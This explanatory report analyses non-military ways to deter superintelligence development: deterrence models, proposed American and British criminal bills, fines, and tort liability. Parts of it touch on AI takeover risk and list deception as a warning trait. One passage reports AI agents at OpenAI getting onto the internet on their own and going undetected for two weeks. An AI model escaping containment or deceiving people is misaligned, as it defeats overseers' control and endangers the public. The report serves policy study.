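# Deterring the development of dangerous advanced AI without military force

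## What has to be deterred, and how deterrence works without force

Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though several AI companies openly aim to. Some researchers and politicians believe that it could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that nobody should build it until people know how to make it safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it.

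A prohibition works only if those who want to build superintelligence decide not to. Deterrence means influencing that decision by changing what they expect to gain or lose. During the Cold War, the word mostly referred to nuclear threats, but governments also deter through criminal law, trade controls, treaties, sanctions and offers of reward.

### The risk argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, argue for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They run an optimisation process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Training for success tends to produce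 systems that pursue goals, and these may differ from the goals the engineers wanted, much as evolution selected for survival and left humans craving ice cream. A system far more capable than people, whose goals left no place for them, would have a reason to take control and the ability to do so. The argument applies to any builder in any country, so a careful state is no safer for holding back if a careless one goes ahead.

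Kraus considers the case unproven. It is unclear how hard alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) is, and developers, unlike evolution, can pause, test and correct. Good security and monitoring might stop a misaligned system from seizing power, and visible accidents might prompt governments to act earlier.

Estimates of the probability vary widely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the responding AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. They also report estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, both for catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.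 All these figures are opinions, with no record of past cases to check them against. They still matter for deterrence because a builder's own estimate of the danger affects its decision whether to proceed.

### The actors

Companies do most of the work on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. They are also the easiest to pressure, because courts can imprison their managers, their investors can lose money, and their suppliers of chips and electricity can refuse to deliver. They are driven partly by the belief that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has given this as a reason for taking part.

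No court can restrain the leading states, the United States and China, but their own fear of the result and the reaction of other states can. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, they estimated that the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both figures are for reaching the 2025 frontier, and it is unknown how far beyond that superintelligence lies.

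Deterrence also has to reach states and groups outside any such bargain. A holdout state refuses to join an agreement or openly defies it, so other governments at least know whom to negotiate with or sanction. A covert project might operate inside a country that has signed the agreement, with or without the government's knowledge. Almost no penalty will deter the project's leaders if they do not expect to be caught.

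### Compute, training runs and FLOP

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train an AI model or to run the finished model to answer questions. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100 is a specialised AI chip whose capacity serves as a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single H100 would need more than a century for that training run. Developers therefore run thousands of chips together.

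This gives governments something physical to control. Chips are expensive (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), few firms can make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But algorithms improve, and the same number of FLOP buys a more capable model each year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that threats against large data centres would probably slow AI progress and would not stop it for good. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks; much of the literature on racing is about AGI, and the strategic reasoning carries over.)

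### Punishment, denial and reward

*What Deters and Why*, a 2018 study from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens a later penalty, such as a prison sentence, a fine or a trade embargo, even if the act succeeds. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Some classic theorists consider denial more persuasive, because a potential aggressor can see the obstacles in its way but has to guess whether anyone will carry out a threatened punishment.

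The study is about invasions, where denial requires troops, and it classes non-military threats as largely punishment. With superintelligence, however, peaceful measures such as withholding chips or stationing inspectors in data centres lower a project's odds of success. This leaves more room for peaceful denial than in most problems that deterrence theorists have studied.

Rewarding compliance makes restraint more attractive. When the United States tries to keep a country from acquiring nuclear weapons, it usually combines threats, mostly non-military, with benefits and security assurances. The benefits and assurances matter because leaders compare an act with its alternatives, and threats do little to deter a government that thinks restraint would be worse. Before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, its leaders were so preoccupied with the risk of losing a client state that they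 played down the risks of invading.

A non-military instrument here means a legal, economic or diplomatic measure that does not attack or sabotage another state's facilities. Airstrikes, physical sabotage and offensive cyber operations by a state are forcible measures. Cyber operations count as forcible even if nobody dies, because a cyberattack that wrecks a foreign data centre does so without that state's consent and invites retaliation, as a bomb would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if data centres became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, a state relying on such threats could threaten only missile strikes. A police raid on an illegal data centre at home is ordinary law enforcement, so it counts as non-military.

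### A simple model

Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes the calculation that deterrence theorists attribute to an adversary. It weighs the costs and benefits of each course by their probability, and complies if compliance comes out ahead. Applied to superintelligence, the calculation needs four quantities. A builder that succeeds gains G. With probability p, somebody catches and stops it, and it then pays a penalty S. If it complies, it receives R. Going ahead is worth (1 − p)G − pS on average, so the builder holds back when

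R + pS > (1 − p)G.

Set G at 100, in arbitrary units. The table gives the penalty that S has to exceed.

| Chance of being caught and stopped | No reward | Reward of 10 | Reward of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 800 | 600 |
| 25% | 300 | 260 | 180 |
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 75% | 33 | 20 | no penalty needed |
| 90% | 11 | 0 | no penalty needed |

If a developer gets a reward of 10 for not building and a prize of 100 for building undetected, deterrence requires a penalty above 80 when the chance of detection is 50%. At 90%, almost any penalty is enough. At 10%, the penalty has to be eight times the prize, which few companies could pay, since bankruptcy limits what a court can collect. Detection has such a large effect because a developer who is caught loses the prize and also pays the penalty. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 80, raising the chance to 60% deters as much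 as raising the penalty to 116.

Suppose the builder fears not only the authorities but also a 10% chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, which it would count as a loss of 1,000. Success is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the builder has no reason to go ahead even if nobody is watching. If it believes the chance of catastrophe is 5%, success is worth 45. With even odds of detection and a reward of 10, the necessary penalty then falls from 80 to 25. Persuading builders of the danger, if the danger is real, can therefore replace a good deal of enforcement.

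### When a rival may build anyway

That result depends on abstention averting the catastrophe. If a rival is certain to build an equally dangerous system, the builder that abstains still faces the 10% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 100. Building first leaves it at −10. Building is therefore worth 90 more than abstaining, and at 50% detection, with the reward of 10, the penalty must again exceed 70. If the rival is likely but not certain to build, the builder's decision depends on that probability. With the same reward and no enforcement, the builder abstains only if it puts the rival's chance of building below 20%.

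*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a similar example. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, so a government that puts its own survival first will build the superintelligence.

This is a problem of assurance, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would. That description is disputed. The pessimistic reading is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives the condition that separates the two cases. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first, B the value of reaching it second, c the shared harm from reckless development, and x a cautious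 country's chance of winning against a reckless one. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual caution becomes stable, but so does mutual racing, because one reckless country is enough to cause the harm to both. In every version of the model the paper examines, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad loss of control must seem to states for them to pause rather than race. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once each state considers loss of control at least 1.6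 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, the ratio has to reach about 8.9. Between the two values, whether a state pauses depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause too. With more technical uncertainty, the thresholds drop to roughly 0.8 and 2.2. A state that lags behind needs a higher ratio than the leader to pause, since cutting corners may be its only chance of winning. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can apply the formulas with their own inputs.

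Katzke and Futerman conclude from the assurance problem that verification, the methods by which parties check each other's compliance, need not be perfect. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both refrain and 1 if both build, while a lone builder gets 2 and a lone abstainer gets 0. A state should then refrain if it sees even an 11% chance that the other will. But if the lone abstainer gets −20, because its rival now dominates it, the required confidence rises to 72%. Since Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority, something like −20 seems the more natural choice, and verification then has to be good, though not perfect.

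A state can also influence whether its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, because they think no such certainty exists. A state that races gives its rival a reason to follow, and one that holds back can still use enforcement to make racing less attractive to its rival. In the model, instruments that raise p for one party also make the other party think it is less likely to be left behind.

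### Where the model breaks down

Nobody knows G, the value of the prize. Those who favour racing assume that the winner could dominate every other state, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it because rivals might steal the technology or be too close behind. If a leader values the prize at 1,000 instead of 100, the penalty required at a 50% chance of detection rises from 80 to 980. The model also assumes that a state that is caught is stopped, but a holdout state that builds in the open is caught at once and may never be stopped. If it keeps the prize, the penalty must be certain and exceed 90, even for a prize worth 100. No trade embargo will match a prize that the state's leaders believe is world domination.

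Leaders also act on their own estimate of the risk. A president who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% still values success at 89, whatever the true risk is. Schaub notes that governments sometimes act abroad chiefly to strengthen their support at home, in which case a foreign threat may even help them. *What Deters and Why* describes decisions to go to war as gradual and muddled, taking shape over months or years with no single moment of calculation. A national AI programme could well grow in the same way.

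Timing is the hardest of these problems for punishment. When rivals meet repeatedly, the prospect of later retaliation can deter cheating, but Abraham and colleagues observe that AGI arrives only once and, in their model, ends the game. Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation to a dangerous system. If it is one year, sanctions that take two years to hurt will not stop the project. And if the system escapes control, there may be nobody left to punish or to carry out the punishment.

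## National bans, licensing and criminal penalties

Criminal law can apply to the steps that lead to a dangerous superintelligence, since punishment comes too late once one exists. Under British law, for example, anyone who develops a chemical weapon faces up to life imprisonment, even if nobody ever uses it. For such a law to deter an AI company, the company's lawyers must be able to tell which work is illegal, and a regulator must be able to see that work while it is under way. The penalty must outweigh the expected gain, and some of it must fall on the people who make the decisions, because managers can disregard a fine that only shareholders bear.

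The regulation of human embryo research gives an idea of when national restrictions work. Since 1990 British law has required a licence for such research and barred laboratories from keeping an embryo for more than 14 days. For decades nobody could keep one alive that long. In 2016 a team at the University of Cambridge grew embryos to the 13th day and then stopped because of the limit. Laboratories find the rule easy to obey because it is a count of days and there is little money to be made by keeping embryos longer. China's restrictions on editing the genes of embryos did not stop the biophysicist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. A court sentenced him to three years in prison a year after they were born.

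Two bills from September 2026, one American and one British, would apply criminal law to superintelligence.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, defined as a system that either outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore cover a broadly superhuman system that showed no sign of hostility, as well as a narrower one that could overthrow governments.

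The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in 12 days. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If Congress never funded the department, the pause would continue indefinitely, so companies would have a reason to want their regulator operating.

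Once the pause ended, Stan reports, companies would need a charter from the department before developing or selling such systems. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A licensing system like this is much easier for a prosecutor to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because the prosecutor only has to prove that a company trained a model above the threshold without a licence, rather than prove what the system can do or would have been able to do. The department could also refuse an application, attach conditions or withdraw a charter.

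Licensing depends on the judgement of officials, who will usually know less about a model than the company that built it. Approval before deployment comes after training, when a dangerous system already exists inside the company and may have escaped, so most of the safety has to come from the check on development plans. Josh Hawley, a Republican U.S. senator, had earlier proposed a way to build up official expertise. His *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

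According to Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the new department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities, and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

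### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the same day that the government would not support it. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and published it the day before Sobel presented it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The introduced bill appears to follow ControlAI's draft closely. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes a definition from the introduced bill that differs from the draft only in small points of grammar, and its outline of the offences and precursor controls is also consistent with the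 draft.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence. Anyone who intentionally works to develop such a system, or to make its development easier, commits an offence, as does anyone who works with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a company's voluntary safety policy is a defence.

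Since a House of Lords ruling in 2003, English courts have generally treated people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. The draft is stricter because it treats a developer as reckless for failing to give the risk due consideration where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently.

Much of the draft concerns precursors, the inputs and abilities that bring superintelligence closer. Precursor resources are measurable inputs, and the Home Secretary must list compute as one. Precursor skills are abilities of the AI system itself. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Precursor accelerants are research goals that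 would make superintelligence much easier to build, and the draft names one, automating AI research.

Suppose a company trains a programming model and finds that it can break into networks by itself. Because the company has materially improved a precursor skill, the draft presumes that its work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution must still show that the company neglected this risk or took it unreasonably. Breaking the government's rules on precautions, for example by failing to filter hacking material out of the training data, would normally be enough to prove this. A secure data centre for the finished system would not help the company's defence on this point, because the draft gives no credit for precautions that manage a superintelligence instead of preventing one.

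The draft does not require any risk for accelerants. Intentionally pursuing automated AI research, which AI companies do openly, is an offence with the same penalties as building superintelligence. But AI research counts as automated only if no person specified or approved the system's methods before each material stage. The clause on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on accelerants has no such wording. A company might therefore stay within the law by having an employee sign off hundreds of machine-written research plans a day.

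The draft relies on compute suppliers to help the government detect dangerous AI development. The Home Secretary would designate large suppliers, which would have to keep a register of their customers, how much compute each customer gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. They would also have to report their total capacity and their biggest customers' shares of it. All suppliers would have to report customers they suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's models without letting the company watch. If a model's precursor skills approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order the work to stop for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

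Concealing information from the regulator or obstructing an inspector carries at most two years in prison, while the offence that the inspector might uncover carries a life sentence, so a guilty manager has an incentive to destroy the records. The draft also contains an error that a defence lawyer could exploit. The provision that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions refers to an offence in clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9).

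### What the fines amount to

Under the draft, a company that develops superintelligence faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulates internet platforms, sets the same maximum. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion and its maximum fine $6.8 billion. If the violation continues, the court may add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, which for Anthropic would be about $9.3 million a day. After a year of violation, the total could reach $10.2 billion.

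In the previous section's model of deterrence, with no reward for compliance, a penalty S deters a builder if the prize is worth less than pS/(1 − p), where p is the chance that somebody catches and stops the builder.

| Chance of being caught and stopped | Largest prize that a $10.2 billion fine outweighs |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $10.2 billion |
| 90% | $92 billion |
| 99% | $1.0 trillion |

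A company that expects superintelligence to do most of the world's paid work would value the technology at well over $1 trillion. A fine based on the company's current turnover is unlikely to deter it unless it is almost certain to be caught.

The fine is even smaller for a fast-growing company, because the 10% applies to turnover in the business year before the offence. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year at that rate, so the maximum fine for an offence in 2026 would be around $560 million. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would face a maximum fine of £18 million and no daily fine. A large group might also do its British work through a subsidiary with little turnover, and prosecutors would then have to convict the parent company to base the fine on the group's turnover.

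Forfeiture matters more than the fine, because without it a convicted company could pay and keep its superintelligence. On conviction the court must confiscate the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data, the source code and the hardware, and must normally order their destruction. The draft makes no exception for hardware that belongs to somebody else. A cloud company might therefore lose chips that it rented out without asking how they would be used, which gives it a strong reason to ask. But a court cannot be sure that it has found every copy of the weights, because a copy fits on a few disks.

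### Prison and dissolution

The draft allows a life sentence for individuals and covers anyone who takes part in a company's offence or is partly responsible for it. To escape conviction, an employee would have to show that they acted without intent, could not reasonably have known about the offence, and took all reasonable steps to stay out of it.

Shareholders cannot serve a prison sentence for a manager. Under the American bill's maximum of 20 years, the expected sentence is ten years if the chance of conviction is 50%, and two years if it is 10%. A founder who expects to change the course of history might accept either. An engineer faces the same maximum but has much less to gain and can easily find other work. Courts would probably be more lenient with junior staff, as the British draft requires them to consider an offender's role and seniority. But a large training run needs many skilled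 people, and the project could stall even if only some of them were deterred. Some would also be willing to report it. Fortune names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind software engineer among the American bill's supporters, and the British draft would protect whistle-blowers and offer them immunity.

Long prison sentences do little to deter crime by themselves. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office likens the bill's 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But American law sets a minimum of 25 years for taking part in the unauthorised development of an atomic weapon. A longer maximum would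 be easy to write into the bill, but it would probably add less deterrence than a few dozen competent inspectors.

Dissolution avoids the main weakness of the fines, because a company's owners lose their whole stake, including the part of its market value that comes from hopes of superintelligence. But a government might not go through with it. In 2002 a criminal conviction destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had 28,000 employees in the United States. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm, and American prosecutors have been wary of indicting large companies since. A government might also hesitate to dissolve an AI company if hospitals, banks and the armed forces depended on its products by the time it broke the law.

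American prosecutors also answer to a president who can decline to bring charges and pardon offenders. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A company executive who believed the government wanted an American company to build superintelligence first would have little fear of the 20-year penalty.

### The laws already in force

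The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that mostly require companies to assess and disclose dangers. None of these laws bans superintelligence or carries a prison sentence.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. However, the Act mainly regulates products and largely exempts research and development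 before a model goes on the market, so it might never apply to a company that built a superintelligence and kept it for itself.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Unlike the EU's rules, the law addresses models that a company uses only internally, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in such use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Fortune reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

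New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles the Californian law and has the same compute and revenue thresholds, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Compute threshold | Maximum fine with $68 billion turnover | Maximum prison term |
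|---|---|---|---|
| American bill | 10²⁵ for the pause and charters; none for the ban | Dissolution of the company | 20 years |
| British draft | None | $6.8 billion, plus $9.3 million a day | Life |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | $2.0 billion | None |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

A company with $68 billion in annual turnover takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes, so the penalties in the American state laws could not deter anyone from building superintelligence. Legislators did not design them to. The laws do help with detection, because a regulator that already receives risk assessments and incident reports from every large developer would have a much better chance of enforcing a ban than one starting from nothing.

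### Whether existing models are already illegal

The sponsors of the American bill changed their definition of a covered system within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September included any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or easy to modify so that it could. On the same day OpenAI released a new model, Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. AGI matches humans by definition, so a prosecutor could have quoted Brockman as evidence that the summary's definition covered Astra. The text of 23 September covers only systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks. This sets a higher threshold, but models keep improving, and the bill has no list of domains or test for measuring human performance in them.

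Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strongest against what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to modify one's own functions, and to deceive humans, which almost any chatbot can do by writing a convincing lie. Casar presented these characteristics as grounds for a ban, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for. The list can safely be broad if the characteristics only trigger an inspection, but the bill bans much of the current industry if they make a system illegal. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI.

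The British draft does not compare AI with humans, but its definition has a similar problem. A model that could knock out police computers across the country could arguably make the police ineffective, and a court might call it a superintelligence even if it had no other remarkable abilities. Sobel has also proposed giving ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres. The definition quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* is narrower and covers only systems that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

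If a criminal ban on superintelligence is vague, cautious companies may give up harmless work, such as training models to find security flaws so that people can fix them, while bolder companies may carry on, betting that no jury will agree on what counts as superintelligence. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that doesn't clearly tell people what it forbids.

A compute threshold is far clearer than a ban on superintelligence, because a developer knows the size of a training run before starting it. But compute is an imperfect measure of danger. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below every threshold in the table, and as algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute. The most workable approach is probably to require a licence above a set amount of compute, have officials lower that amount as algorithms improve, and keep the vaguer ban on superintelligence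 for extreme cases. The difficulty of defining superintelligence is a serious objection to relying on the ban alone, but a much weaker objection to licensing.

### Abilities discovered after training

Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from the plan for its training run. They learn them by testing the finished model, and sometimes only after its release, when users give it better tools. By then, a developer that had built superintelligence would already have broken a law against building it. Testing can also miss problems for a while. Sanders's office says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own in July 2026, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

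A law that punishes dangerous results may discourage companies from looking for them, since a worrying test score could be used as evidence against the company. To counter this, the British draft would require the government to set up a self-reporting scheme for developers that took the prescribed precautions but got a dangerous result by accident. It would also let inspectors run their own tests, so a company could not protect itself by not testing. Still, the scheme can only reassure developers if its terms are clear, and the draft leaves those terms to later regulations.

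The American requirement for a plan before development is better timed, but officials would have to predict what a training run will produce, which even developers cannot do reliably. Officials could allow only small increases in scale and require tests after each one. This would not rule out a sudden jump in ability, but it would limit how far a company could scale up between tests.

### Moving abroad

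The British draft applies only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. A laboratory that kept its researchers in London and rented chips in another country could therefore still be guilty, but one that moved entirely would not be. The drafters could have chosen to cover work abroad. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act applies to British nationals anywhere in the world, and the American ban on developing atomic weapons applies to Americans abroad. With a similar clause for superintelligence, the founders of a relocated company could be prosecuted if they returned home.

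Relocating is also harder for an AI company than for a shell company. An AI company needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a few hundred rare specialists, many of whom have families and would change jobs rather than move abroad to avoid prison. If the United States banned superintelligence, few other places would have enough computing capacity, and the bill would direct the government to use export controls and agreements with allies to counter development there. Sanders had already introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to halt the construction of new data centres in the United States.

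A foreign rival that never operated in the United States would not need to relocate to avoid an American ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and this estimate applies whether the pause is voluntary or required by law. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares part of this concern. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban.

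Within one country, a ban solves the problem that a company achieves nothing by stopping alone. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said in the past that they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. A company that keeps such a promise on its own loses ground to its competitors, but a law that binds them all keeps it from falling behind the domestic competitors that obey.

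### The state's own projects

Governments often exempt themselves from such laws. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Sanders and Casar's summary forbids any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence but does not mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. "Entity" is broader, but if a bill is intended to cover the Pentagon, naming it would be safer. An exemption would also weaken the ban's effect on other countries, since a law that stops OpenAI but not the American military gives China's leaders no reason to be reassured.

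The British draft is better on this point because its prohibitions expressly bind the Crown, which legally includes government departments. But the part on inspections and penalties has no such clause, and British statutes normally bind the Crown only if they make this clear. If the Ministry of Defence started a superintelligence project, the Home Secretary would have to send inspectors into a colleague's department, and the ministry could argue that they had no right to enter.

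## Liability, insurance, taxes and mutual slowdowns for companies

A company deciding whether to train a more powerful model compares what it expects to earn with what it expects to pay. The risk to people outside the company does not enter that comparison unless the company has to pay for it. A project can therefore be profitable even when the expected harm to everyone else exceeds the profit. Courts, insurers and tax authorities can change the calculation without having to define superintelligence. In the first section's model, damages raise the penalty S, rewards for safer work raise R, and a cap on profits lowers the prize G. A tax makes every attempt more expensive, whether or not anything goes wrong.

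### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Tort law lets people sue those who harm them, so a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money to prevent them. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this deterrent fails for advanced AI because most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. A developer that expects to pay only for smaller accidents will take too little care.

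Weil, a law professor, wants to collect the money earlier. When an AI system causes a small accident that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, and no court could ever collect it. Suppose the model also has a 10% chance of causing a lesser accident that a court can deal with. For the developer to face the full $10 billion on average, the award after that accident has to be

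$10 billion ÷ 0.10 = $100 billion.

The developer then goes ahead only if it expects the model to earn at least $10 billion after its other costs. A precaution that costs $3 billion and halves the chance of disaster is worth paying for, because it lowers the expected award by $5 billion. But the jury has to estimate the chance of disaster. If it chooses one in a million, the award is $1 billion. If it chooses one in 1,000, the award is $1 trillion. AI researchers disagree at least that widely about the danger.

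The scheme could also lead companies to hide warnings of a disaster rather than prevent it. Suppose the developer spends $1 billion on a filter that cuts the chance of the lesser accident from 10% to 1%. With a fixed award of $100 billion, its expected payment falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, though the disaster is just as likely as before. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could encourage companies to eliminate warning shots in this way. He therefore wants the award to depend heavily on how much working to prevent that kind of accident also reduces the risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke out of its test environment would lead to a huge award, while a chatbot that gave bad tax advice would lead to little or none.

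American law would have to change for liability to deter dangerous AI development. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and tightly restricts punitive damages. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

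Punitive damages are the harder problem. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. The award Weil proposes would mostly punish a risk to people outside the case. If an accident did $5 million of provable damage, the usual constitutional ceiling would be about $45 million, far below $100 billion. Congress might avoid the problem with a civil penalty payable to the government, but this would require a new law.

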